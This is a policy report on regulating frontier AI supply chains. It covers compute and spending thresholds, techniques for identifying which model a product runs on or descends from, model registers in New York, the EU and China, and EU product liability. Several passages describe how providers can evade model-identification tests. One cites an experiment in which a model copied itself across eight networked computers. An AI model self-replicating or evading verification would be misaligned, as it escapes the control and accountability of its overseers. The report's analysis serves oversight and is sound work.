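If a developer can escape duties by dividing up its models and training runs, one answer is to attach the duties to the company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their rules would cover the few large companies that develop the most powerful AI. A company would qualify through a measure such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development, rather than by having a model that passed a computing threshold.

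They argue that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do, since developers can also improve results by using more compute when the model answers. A rule about a single model may also miss the many risks that come from how a company behaves, such as how well it protects its weights and how it uses its models internally before release.

Under this approach D would gain nothing by distilling M into a smaller model, because D's duties would not depend on the size of either model. Splitting the training between four sister companies would not help either, as long as the law added up the whole group's spending. But if the law counted each company separately, the owners could split the budget just as they could split the computing. A law that regulates companies therefore needs a rule on affiliates even more than a law that regulates models does.

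The main objection is that a spending threshold would leave out small companies with dangerous models. Firm S spent about $6 million on computing for its student model, and F, the fine-tuner, spent less. Williams and colleagues point out that even a less advanced model could pose unacceptable risks if someone improved it enough. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may need to pass further laws if they do. A threshold could also cover the wrong companies, such as a carmaker that spends a billion dollars on driving software, unless the law counted only spending on general-purpose models.

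California and New York already combine the two approaches to some extent. But most of the duties there apply only to companies that pass both the computing threshold and the revenue threshold, so those duties cover fewer companies than they would under either test alone. A law that applied to any developer meeting either a spending test or a capability test could cover D's whole group under the first and a small developer with a capable model under the second.

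Spending and revenue are also easier to check, because they appear in audited accounts, while outsiders can usually only estimate training compute. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. It could also recommend counting affiliates' computing along with their revenue, which would stop sister companies from staying below the threshold by splitting a training run.

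## How can outsiders tell which model a product runs on?

P, the German application company, can ask the model behind its product for its name, but the answer is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models can correctly give their own name, and even fewer their version. Many give the name of another company's model, usually because their developers trained them on that model's answers. For example, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4. The reseller R can also use hidden instructions to make a model give any name R chooses.

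### Identifying a model by its answers

LLMmap, a method by Pasquini and colleagues, sends a product eight questions and uses a small machine-learning model to compare the answers with those of known models. A good question gets different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model, even when its hidden instructions change. "Who created you?" works well, and so do harmful requests, because models word their refusals differently.

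The researchers simulated many applications built on 42 models. LLMmap identified the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% with three. When the team left a model out of training and only later added its answers to the reference database, accuracy fell to 81.2%. The lower figure is a better guide to everyday use, because developers keep releasing new models. LLMmap was least accurate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it confused with another company's fine-tuned version. A regulator trying to distinguish developer D's model M from firm F's fine-tuned version could have the same trouble.

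LLMmap does much worse when a product has long, specialised instructions. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested LLMmap on 12 models behind 18 sets of instructions, many from public collections written for services such as shopping or medical assistants. LLMmap picked the right model from 27 candidates 36.6% of the time. Its fixed questions also stood out, and a filter for off-topic requests rejected 133 of 144.

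In their own method, Li and colleagues ask the product questions that suit it. They then give each candidate model the beginning of the product's answer, have it continue, and compare the continuation with what the product wrote. Because the beginning they supply is long, the product's hidden instructions have less effect on the comparison. The method picked the right model 80.6% of the time and ranked it in the top three 90.3% of the time.

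The model behind a plain API should be easier to identify than the model in a finished product, because the API lets the tester write the instructions. When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on their own API endpoints, it missed 5% of the substituted models and wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine ones. P could therefore test R's API fairly reliably, but P's customers would find it harder to test P's product.

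An operator who expects a test can also interfere with it. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced answers that contained a model's name or a typical refusal, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. They then recovered most of the loss by asking other kinds of questions. R could instead send suspected tests to the real M and other requests to a cheaper model, so P should test with ordinary requests from an ordinary account.

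Some methods do well only on the data their designers used. Many APIs report how many tokens a request contained, and models divide text into tokens differently, so the counts are a clue to which model is running. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports that a test based on this clue was perfect during development. On new data, only half the cases were suitable for the test, and it found only half the true matches among those.

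### Comparing two services statistically

If P can query both R's API and D's official API, it can test whether their answers differ by more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a method for this. An invented example with four answers from each service shows how it works.

P asks each API four times to name a fruit. D's answers are "apple" three times and "pear" once, while R's are "apple" once and "pear" three times. P first measures how often answers from the same API match. Three of the six possible pairs of D's answers match, which gives 0.5, and R's answers also give 0.5. P then pairs each of D's answers with each of R's, and 6 of the 16 pairs match, which gives 0.375. The difference score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

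To judge whether 0.25 is high, P pools the eight answers and splits them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 splits, 34 score at least 0.25. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about half the time, so P has no reason to suspect R.

Now suppose D's API returns "apple" four times and R's returns "pear" four times. The score is 2, and only 2 of the 70 divisions reach it, or about 3%. Testers often flag any result below 5%, so P would flag R. But R may be honest, which would make the flag a false alarm. If M is equally likely to return either fruit, two sets of four answers from M will split this way about once in 128 attempts. P could also miss a substitute that happens to give the same answers as M.

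Gao and colleagues' test used longer answers and counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. They set the false-alarm rate at 5%. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected 77.4% of cases in which they had compressed a model to make it cheaper to run or added a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) to its answers. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but for some pairs of Llama models it detected only about three-quarters of swaps. Zhang and colleagues also checked the test and got less favourable results, with 4.67% false alarms and 18.67% misses.

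In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each. The test flagged 11. If all 31 had served Meta's weights faithfully, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced one or two flags, so chance cannot explain most of the 11. A flagged host may have substituted another model, but it may instead have compressed the right one, added a watermark, or set it up incorrectly.

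The test needs answers from the real model under the same instructions and settings. P's customers cannot see P's instructions, so they could not run the test on P's product. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that takes one answer per prompt from the suspect service and about 100 from a trusted copy of the model. The tester must also see the probabilities the trusted copy assigned to each word. D could do this with M, and anyone with enough computing power could do it with an open-weight model, but P could not do it with M.

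### Tracing a model's ancestry

None of this establishes whether F made its model from M. The strongest evidence for that is in the weights. Each layer of a neural network contains many small processing units, and their order is arbitrary. If two developers train models separately from random starting weights, there is no reason to expect unit 17 in one to resemble unit 17 in the other, whereas fine-tuning an existing model usually leaves its units in the same places.

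Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match each unit with the most similar one in the other model and check whether the two orders agree. Five units can appear in 120 orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 times. Real layers have thousands of units, so a chance match is extremely unlikely. The team compared 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs.

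One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, which the researchers put at 37.5% of Llama 2's training budget. That is slightly more than the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers. The test can therefore still link a model to its original developer after some of the legal duties have passed to the modifier.

Someone trying to hide a model's ancestry can shuffle the units, which defeats this test without changing how the model behaves. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that first realigns the units. It also works on models with different architectures, and it recognised related models even after the team had retrained whole layers from scratch. It has no mathematically guaranteed error rate, but on 141 unrelated pairs, low scores were about as common as chance would predict.

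*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a faster way to compare weights that still works after the weights have been shuffled. On small experimental models, the method separated every fine-tuned or compressed descendant from the unrelated models. It also correctly classified ten public models, three of which descended from Llama 2. It works only if the two models have the same number of layers and the same layer widths. It also cannot show which model came first, so if F claimed that D had copied F's model, a regulator would need dated records to settle the dispute.

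Both papers treat a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher because its developer started with fresh weights. These tests would connect F's model to M, but they would not connect S's distilled model to its teacher.

If F keeps its weights private, outsiders have to compare behaviour. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes asking the suspect model many varied questions and counting how often its answers match those of the supposed parent. The tester does the same with unrelated control models, because some answers will match by coincidence. A poorly chosen set of controls could make an ordinary resemblance look suspicious.

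D could also use the order in which M saw its training documents. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests for traces of that order in a suspect model or a piece of text. The tests are fairly expensive and require D's training records, which developers may not want to disclose.

### Evidence of distillation

The best evidence against S may come from D's own records, like those Anthropic relied on when it accused three Chinese laboratories. These records can show that S collected M's answers, but not that S trained a particular model on them.

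A student model that calls itself M is another clue, but a weak one. The internet is full of chatbot-written text, so the student can pick up M's name from its training data even if its developer never queried M.

D could prepare for this by putting a watermark in M's answers. In a scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists before the model chooses each token, and the model slightly favours one of them. If each list contains half the vocabulary, a 200-token text without the watermark would have about 100 tokens from the favoured list, and fewer than one such text in 10,000 would have 130 or more. A student trained on enough watermarked answers can pick up the same preference, which D can then look for in the student's answers.

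Only someone with the key can check for this kind of watermark, so P would need D's help. Rewriting or translating an answer weakens the pattern, and short answers contain too few tokens for a reliable count. Answers that S collected before D introduced the watermark don't contain it. The watermark is also a poor safeguard for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model can usually switch it off.

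### Sealed hardware

A company that runs a model can also prove which one it is running. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which protects programs and data from the machine's owner. The processor computes a hash of the software and weights it has loaded, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them. It then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. P can compare the signed hash with the one the model's developer published. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Cai and colleagues that evaluates this approach as a defence against model substitution.

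This check makes most sense when P rents an open-weight model from a host it does not fully trust. The host must own suitable machines and agree to the check, which an honest host might do to win customers. R is unlikely to agree. Researchers with physical access to such machines have extracted secret keys from them, and the host has the same access.

The signature proves which file is running but not where the file came from. If a host runs F's version of M, the processor will confirm that it is F's version, but P still won't know that F started from M.

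D has a simpler option for M, because M runs on D's own computers. D could digitally sign each answer together with the request. R could pass on the signature but not forge it, so P could check that D's service had produced the answer. P would still have to trust D, but no longer R, about which model produced the answer.

### Model cards, licences and bills of materials

P would not need any of these tests if every company recorded which model it had started from. Many developers publish a model card, a document that describes a model's training, intended uses and limits. Thakur and Khoury point out that relying on the card requires an honest distributor, since anyone who republishes a model can rewrite it. A card can also be accurate but vague. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, describes RakutenAI 3.0 in its card as "leveraging the best from the open-source community". The description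 doesn't name a base model, and it could fit either a fine-tuned model or one trained from scratch with open-source tools.

A licence can require a company to name the model its product uses. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Smaller products don't have to display the name, so their users may never see it.

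Licence terms also tend to disappear as models change hands. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers nearly two million models on Hugging Face. It reports that modified versions often carry a more permissive licence than the original, even when the original licence forbids this, and that their model cards tend to be shorter. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt and colleagues, 2025) follows models into open-source software. In 35.5% of the cases where a model became part of an application, the application's licence dropped restrictions in the model's licence. P could therefore read the licence on its copy carefully and still unknowingly break the original terms.

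A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. P could use them to record that its product contains F's model and that F made that model from M. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require such a list by name.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, will require manufacturers to keep a software bill of materials from December 2027. The bill need only cover the top-level components, so even if the Act treats a model as a component, P might have to list F's model but not M. It is unclear whether P must list a model that it reaches only through an API. Manufacturers don't have to publish the list, so P's customers may never see it. A regulator would also have to check the entries, for the same reason that Britain had to start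 checking its register of company owners.

### Two cases in which outsiders identified the base model

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes programming software, launched a coding model called Composer 2. VentureBeat reports that the announcement did not mention Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model Cursor had built it on. Within hours, a developer identified the underlying model by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on their own computer and finding the model's identifier in plain text. Cursor then confirmed that it had used Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

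The omission did not necessarily break any rule. Briefly's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says the Kimi account on X congratulated Cursor and confirmed an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor later described its use of Kimi in a technical paper, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The discovery depended on a label that Cursor could easily have changed.

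Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as the original training, or nine times the EU's threshold of one-third of that amount. Cursor would then probably count as the provider of Composer 2 in the EU, with its own duties under Article 53. Outsiders cannot work out Cursor's figure from the model's answers.

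The other case involved Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral. Zhu and colleagues compared its weights directly with those of Meta's Llama 2-70B and confirmed that Miqu descended from it. Nobody outside Cursor could do the same with Composer 2, because its weights are private.

### What could a regulator prove?

Even an accurate test produces many false accusations if a regulator uses it widely. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 endpoints, 100 of which secretly serve the wrong model, and the test has the error rates Zhang and colleagues found for LLMmap. It would correctly flag 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag 27 of the other 900, so 22% of the 122 flagged endpoints would be falsely accused. That would be accurate enough to decide whom to investigate but not whom to fine.

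The regulator could repeat the test on different days and add a second test that works differently. It should fix the threshold in advance and set some data aside for a final check, as *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* recommends. Otherwise, R's lawyers could argue that the regulator kept adjusting the test until R failed. Repeating the test would not remove errors caused by a faulty reference database, because they would recur each time.

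The table sets out the best technical evidence for five claims and what a regulator would still have to establish in other ways.

| Claim | Best technical evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| R does not serve the M it advertises | Repeated fingerprint and equality tests against D's own API | Whether R knew, and what its other customers received |
| P's product runs on M | D's account records, or answers that D has signed | Whether P uses other models as well |
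| F's model comes from M | A comparison of weights | How much computing F used, and whether D gave permission |
| S distilled M | D's account records, or traces of D's watermark in the student | How much of the student's ability came from M |
| A host runs the file it advertises | A signed hash from sealed hardware | Where the file came from |

The gap in F's case matters most under the EU's rules, which base F's duties mainly on how much computing it used. Comparing weights can show that F started from M, but a regulator would need F's training records or its bills from a computing provider to establish that amount. The tests also cannot identify the person who runs R.

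Someone must also hold the genuine model for comparison. D will not want to give M's weights to outsiders, but a court may not trust D to run the test, especially if F is a competitor. An independent laboratory could compare the two sets of weights in confidence. For tests that rely on training records, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* suggests that a developer could disclose only part of the records, such as the order in which its model was trained on Wikipedia articles. Outsiders could then check the result without seeing the rest of the training data.

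## Would a register of models and their controllers close the gaps?

Technical tests can sometimes link a model to its parent, but they can't show who runs R or where a regulator can contact S. A register could, if companies had to file accurate entries. The EU and China already require some such entries, and New York will from January 2027, with each jurisdiction's rules covering a different part of the chain.

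### New York's ownership statement

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or any information in it changes materially. The developer must also pay a share of the regulator's costs.

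The statement gives the developer's trading names, its main address and New York offices, and three people the regulator can contact. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer or has done so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%.

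The 5% threshold is much stricter than the usual 25% in anti-money-laundering law. If five nominees each held 20% of D, New York would get all five names, while a 25% test would reveal none. The woman giving them orders would still appear only if somebody disclosed the arrangement. The five-year rule stops an owner from avoiding disclosure by selling a stake just before the filing date.

The 50% threshold is weak because large listed companies often have no majority owner and so would name nobody. A founder with 15% of the shares but most of the votes might not appear either, since the act defines neither "interest" nor beneficial ownership. A privately held developer with a listed parent seems to meet both conditions, and the section does not settle which threshold applies.

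The regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, sees the whole ownership statement. It must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the law leaves open whether the list will show owners. The New York State Legislature exempted incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's freedom of information law, but not ownership statements, so journalists could at least request them.

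The fine for a missing ownership statement, or for false information that the developer fails to correct, is $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The attorney general may also be able to seek the act's much larger civil penalties, which apply when a large developer fails to transmit a required document. The ownership statement appears to be such a document, and the daily fine is in addition to other penalties.

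In the hypothetical chain, only D would have to file. D's statement would name the owners D shares with its affiliate A, but not A itself. D would not have to renew the statement after licensing M's weights to F, because F would get a copy and D would still own the model.

### What the EU records

Article 52, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires D's notification to the European Commission to include the information needed to show that M meets the criterion for systemic risk. The same article, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. D could be fined far more for ignoring its duties than it could in New York. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at €15 million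 or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

P would learn from the list that M poses systemic risk. The list would include F's version or S's student only if the Commission designated that model or its developer had to notify the Commission.

A separate EU database covers finished systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that companies must register themselves and their system before selling it for one of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment. They must also register a system intended for one of these areas if they have judged it not to be high-risk. Without this requirement, a company that wrongly cleared its own system would leave no record for a regulator to check. The Commission proposed dropping the requirement in the Digital Omnibus, but the Parliament and the Council restored it with simplified content, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI: the trilogue deal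 is done*, an e-alert from June 2026. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital laws.

P will have little reason to register before December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin to apply. Even then, its entry will mainly record that the system exists and who provides it. A regulator who learned of a fault in M could not rely on the database to find the products that run on it.

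### How China links a product to its model

China's filing system does make that link for some services. A company that offers a generative AI service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company whose product only calls a filed model, through an API or otherwise, goes through a lighter registration. According to 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the city of Guangzhou, filings go through the provincial office to the national regulator, while local offices handle registrations.

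Companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications by the end of October, according to the regulator's latest count in 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from 20 November. The notice also requires applications already in use to display the name of the model behind them and its filing or registration number, prominently or on the product's information page. Since 9 November the public has been able to look up entries on a single website, which 国家网信办's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026) announced.

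If P ran a public chatbot in China on a filed model, its users could therefore find out which model it used. F's version would probably need its own filing, since the lighter procedure is for products that call a filed model directly. P's recruitment software might need neither, because it is for employers and unlikely to sway public opinion. Article 2 of 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) also excludes companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

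China has fewer registered applications than filed services, which looks low because a single model can support thousands of products. Some products fall outside the rules, but others are simply unregistered, including most of the relays Qian studied. The gap is narrowing, though. In September and October, registered applications grew by 31% and filed services by 12%.

Other governments may not want to copy the whole system. Whether it covers a service depends on that service's influence on the public, and a state can use it to control what people read as well as to make AI safer. But a country could require companies to name the models in their products without requiring state approval before launch.

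### Three proposals

Convergence Analysis, a think tank, has proposed national registers of the most advanced models. These registers would mostly list developers like D, whom regulators can already find.

Williams and colleagues want a register to cover some modifiers as well. A company or individual that modifies an already regulated model would register only if it knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had some other reason to believe the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer or a marked improvement in the model's performance on dangerous tasks. The modifier would tell the authority which model it changed, how, and what it planned to do with the result. It would also have to show that the risk was acceptable or that it had taken measures to reduce it.

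Heavy use of computing power would be another warning sign. The paper suggests setting the computing threshold very high at first, for example at 10% of the amount that brings an original model under regulation. Based on the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, that would be 10^24 FLOP, which F's 3×10^24 would exceed. Based on California's and New York's 10^26, it would be 10^25, which F would not reach. In either case, F would still have to register if it had knowingly removed M's safeguards, but it might not if it had weakened them by accident without noticing.

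*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, goes much further. It proposes registering every AI agent that takes consequential actions, along with the data the agent uses, and tying each to an identified person or company. The register would also record who holds each layer of a system, from the computers it runs on to the logs of what it did. If a layer failed, a court could look up who controlled it. Cars and ships are registered in a similar way, which doesn't prevent accidents but does identify someone who has to answer for them.

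The paper argues that an agent should be registered when it is created, because a later entry would not record who authorised the agent's earlier actions. It also argues that the register should be independent of AI companies, so that governments do not have to rely on vendors' claims about their own products. One company, Nooriam, developed and maintains the technical protocols, so a government that adopted the design would depend on Nooriam for testing and certification until another body took over. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the economic effect of registration.

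### What a minimal entry could look like

A much smaller register might be enough to trace a model. Each entry would need five fields: the model or product, its parent model, the controller, a responsible person in the jurisdiction, and the date of the last change. The controller is whoever can change how the model behaves or withdraw it. The responsible person is someone the local authorities can summon and fine. The table shows these fields for the hypothetical chain, assuming an EU register and that P's product runs on F's version. The model names and dates are invented.

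| Who files | Model or product | Parent model | Controller | Responsible person in the EU | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | M | None | D | D's EU representative | 2 March 2026 |
| F | M-F | M | F | F's managing director | 14 May 2026 |
| S | S-1 | M, by distillation | S | None | 9 June 2026 |
| R | "R-1", access to M | M, unchanged | D for the model, R for access | None | 1 July 2026 |
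| A | Access to M | M, unchanged | D for the model, A for access | D's EU representative | 2 March 2026 |
| P | Recruitment software | M-F | F for the model, P for the product | P's managing director | 20 September 2026 |

Suppose D discovers that M reveals private data from its training. A regulator could search for entries that list M as the parent and find F, S, R and A. A second search, for M-F, would find P. This would work even if P knew nothing about D, because each company names only the model it received.

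EU food law uses the same principle. Williams and colleagues describe its rule of "one step back – one step forward", under which a food business must be able to identify who supplied a product and whom it supplied in turn. If an ingredient proves contaminated, the authorities can follow these records to every product that contains it. The businesses keep the records themselves and produce them on request, which is cheaper than a central register. But the authorities can't trace a product past a company that has lost its records or disappeared, and they discover the gap only when they need the records.

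A sixth field, for the computing used, would help with modifications that are small individually but large in total. In the earlier example, X, Y and Z fine-tuned M in turn. Each stayed below the EU's one-third threshold, but together they used 90% as much computing as D. If the register linked their entries, a regulator could add up the figures.

The entries could include each company's registration number instead of a list of its owners, so that the authorities could look up the owners in the ordinary company register. This would avoid collecting the same data twice but would fail for a company formed in Delaware, because the United States no longer makes American companies report their owners. The operator of an AI register would have to ask those companies for the information directly, as New York will.

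The register would identify whom to ask, and not knowing this is the main problem with R and S. It would not give anyone a duty to test a model. The regulator would learn from F's entry that F modified M, but F would still owe nothing under the one-third rule. The register also would not give P the test results that D keeps confidential. Everyone can identify A, but it operates abroad, so the useful field in its entry is the responsible person, provided that person has something to lose in the EU.

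R and S are also the least likely to fill in their entries honestly. S has the same reason to hide M here as in its training summary, so it would probably enter "None" as the parent model. R might name a cousin as the responsible person.

### How far does the comparison with money laundering hold?

Registers of company owners have the same problem with false entries, and lawmakers can reuse some of the solutions. But AI models differ from companies and money in ways that limit what a register can do.

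| Issue | In money laundering | With AI models | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominees | A front man appears as owner or director | A company names a responsible person with no power over the model | Yes |
| Thresholds | Owners hold 24% to stay below 25% | Modifiers stop training just below a compute threshold | Yes |
| Verification | Registers that accept any name fill up with false ones | A false parent model or controller is as easy to enter | Yes |
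| Copying | Money that reaches one account has left another | Weights stay with the sender and can multiply at almost no cost | No |
| Gatekeepers | Large payments usually pass through a bank | A downloaded model can run on the user's own machine | Only for hosted models and products |
| Control | Whoever controls the company decides what it does with its assets | Anyone with the weights can change their copy's behaviour, whoever owns the developer | Only in part |
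| Who is behind it | Usually a human hidden behind a company | Often an individual with no company at all | Only in part |

Good drafting could mostly fix the problems in the first three rows. To deal with nominees, a law could accept someone as the responsible person only if they have the authority to withdraw the product from the market. To stop modifiers from gaming a compute threshold, it could add a test based on what changed, as Williams and colleagues do with safeguards. Verification is harder, but in one respect the technical evidence is better for models than for company owners. A laboratory that can compare two sets of weights can check whether F's model came from M, whereas no such test can reveal whom a nominee obeys. However, comparing weights would show nothing about the origin of S's student.

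The most important difference is that models can be copied. Each bank in a payment chain records where the money came from and where it went, and freezing the last account stops the money. If F publishes M-F, thousands of people can download it in a day. The register entry for M-F would still be accurate, but it would not show those copies, and F could not recall them.

AI models may be able to copy themselves without a person's help. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers in a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the computers trivially easy to break into, so the result is little evidence of what would happen on well-defended networks. But a register of the people behind each copy would have no one to list for copies made this way, except perhaps whoever started the first one.

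People can also use a downloaded model without going through an intermediary, whereas a customer making a payment goes through a bank. EU law requires sellers of certain chemicals that can be used in bombs to check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. That works partly because a buyer who wants more ammonium nitrate has to go back to a seller, but someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it without going back to the supplier.

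Other companies in the chain could help enforce a register. Model hubs could refuse to publish a modified model unless the uploader names its parent model and a contact. Cloud companies could require a registration number before hosting a model for the public, and app stores could require one before listing an app. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that in July 2023 one leading app store in China removed nearly 100 apps that offered access to ChatGPT because they lacked the required operating permit. These companies can keep unregistered models out of ordinary shops and products, but not off private computers.

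Ownership and control also separate more easily with a model. Suppose a pension fund owns 6% of D. New York's statement will name the fund, which probably has no say in M's safeguards, but not F, which may have removed them. P can change what M does with a few lines of instructions without owning any part of it. A register built only on beneficial ownership would help a regulator collect a fine or spot a common owner, such as the one behind D and A. It would do little to help the regulator get a fault repaired, because that requires knowing who controls the model.

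An individual who modifies a model has no chain of companies behind them, but may be known only by an account name on a model hub. Britain's identity checks for company directors would be a poor precedent, because a student would have to prove her identity before sharing even a low-risk model, such as one that sorts recipes. Requiring a verified name only from people who publish risky modifications makes more sense, though someone would have to decide which modifications are risky.

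### Burden and secrecy

The cost of a register depends almost entirely on whom it covers. FinCEN estimated that a first ownership report would cost an American company about $680. At that price, entries for the nearly two million models on Hugging Face would cost more than $1.3 billion, and few of those models would interest a regulator. A five-field entry should cost less, but someone would still have to check the entries, and a regulator with two million would check very few.

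A narrow register avoids most of this. Williams and colleagues limit theirs to risky changes to models that are already regulated, and would consider an exemption where the original developer has shown that a model is harmless even without safeguards. They also see light duties such as registration as a way for regulators to learn who the modifiers are before deciding whether to impose stricter rules. But a narrow register relies on modifiers to judge their own risk, and a firm that underestimates its risk stays off it. The EU addressed this problem by making companies register even the systems they had cleared themselves.

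Companies will also object to revealing their suppliers and customers. If P's entry is public, its competitors will learn which model it chose, and D's competitors will learn that P is worth approaching. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a "name-blind" record that does not display the contents of contracts. That would protect companies but leave P's customers unable to see who was responsible for the model.

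A better reason to keep some entries confidential is that a public register would help people find models with weakened safeguards. A sensible register would show everyone the model, its parent and the responsible person for products on sale, but show only the authorities what a modifier did to the safeguards. Ownership registers in the EU already give the authorities more access than they give the public.

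### Would only honest companies register?

The people who most need to be on a register have the strongest reasons to avoid it. Williams and colleagues expect that some modifiers would ignore a duty to register because they lack the resources to comply or think enforcement is unlikely. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that its system reduces harm only in proportion to the share of agents registered. Figures from China suggest that many products can remain outside even a compulsory system. The Chinese regulator dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a campaign, according to results published in July 2026 and reported in *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That is over six times the number of services and applications on the regulator's register by the end of October, but it is not a count of unregistered products, because products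 can break the rules in other ways.

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach to give legal protections to companies that register their AI agents. An honest firm might then find registration worthwhile, but R probably would not, because it gains more from staying anonymous.

Putting the duty on whoever deals with an unregistered company may be more effective. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that organisations should refuse to let their systems interact with agents that cannot show a valid registration. Similarly, a law could forbid P from building a recruitment product on an unregistered model, which would bind P even if R stayed hidden. A missing entry would also be a warning to P, who today cannot tell whether a missing name is unusual.

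A register's effect would depend on how many customers care about it. Employers, hospitals and banks answer to regulators and have reputations to protect, so they would mostly comply. A fraudster who downloads M-F to write convincing emails has no customers to lose and therefore no reason to check the register.

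## Who pays when a model that passed through many hands causes harm?

Companies test, document and register models before anyone gets hurt. If those measures fail, liability law decides who compensates the victim. The threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to take care where regulation doesn't require it. Firm F used too little computing power to have a model developer's duties under the AI Act, but a person injured by its version of M can still sue it.

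Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers liable for damage caused by their defective products, even if they were not careless. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old law for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. According to the recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (2024), software is now a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

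A component can be any item, tangible or intangible, and a digital service counts as one if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. Although the articles and these recitals do not name general-purpose models, M should therefore count as a component of P's product whether P runs the weights itself or calls M through an API.

### Which harms count

The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use for work. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not support a claim on their own.

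That excludes the most likely victim of P's recruitment software. If it marks down an applicant for her age, the Directive doesn't compensate her for the discrimination or any lost salary. She would need anti-discrimination law, which in Germany mainly gives her a claim against the employer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for AI agents that handle money. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, the American bank, makes the client bear its agent's losses.

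To see how the Directive works, suppose P also sells an app that controls household appliances using F's version of M, and that all the companies first put their products on the market in 2027. The app switches on a cooker in an empty Munich kitchen, starting a fire that burns Anna, who lives upstairs and has never heard of P.

### Whom Anna can sue

Anna can start by suing P, which made the app. A manufacturer is also liable for defective components it built into its product, so she does not need to know that F, D or M exists. She can also sue the maker of a defective component, which could be F, D or both.

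D is in California. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the Directive also makes its importer and authorised representative liable, and a European court can reach these companies more easily. If there is neither, the fulfilment service is liable alongside the manufacturer. A fulfilment service is a company that handles at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching.
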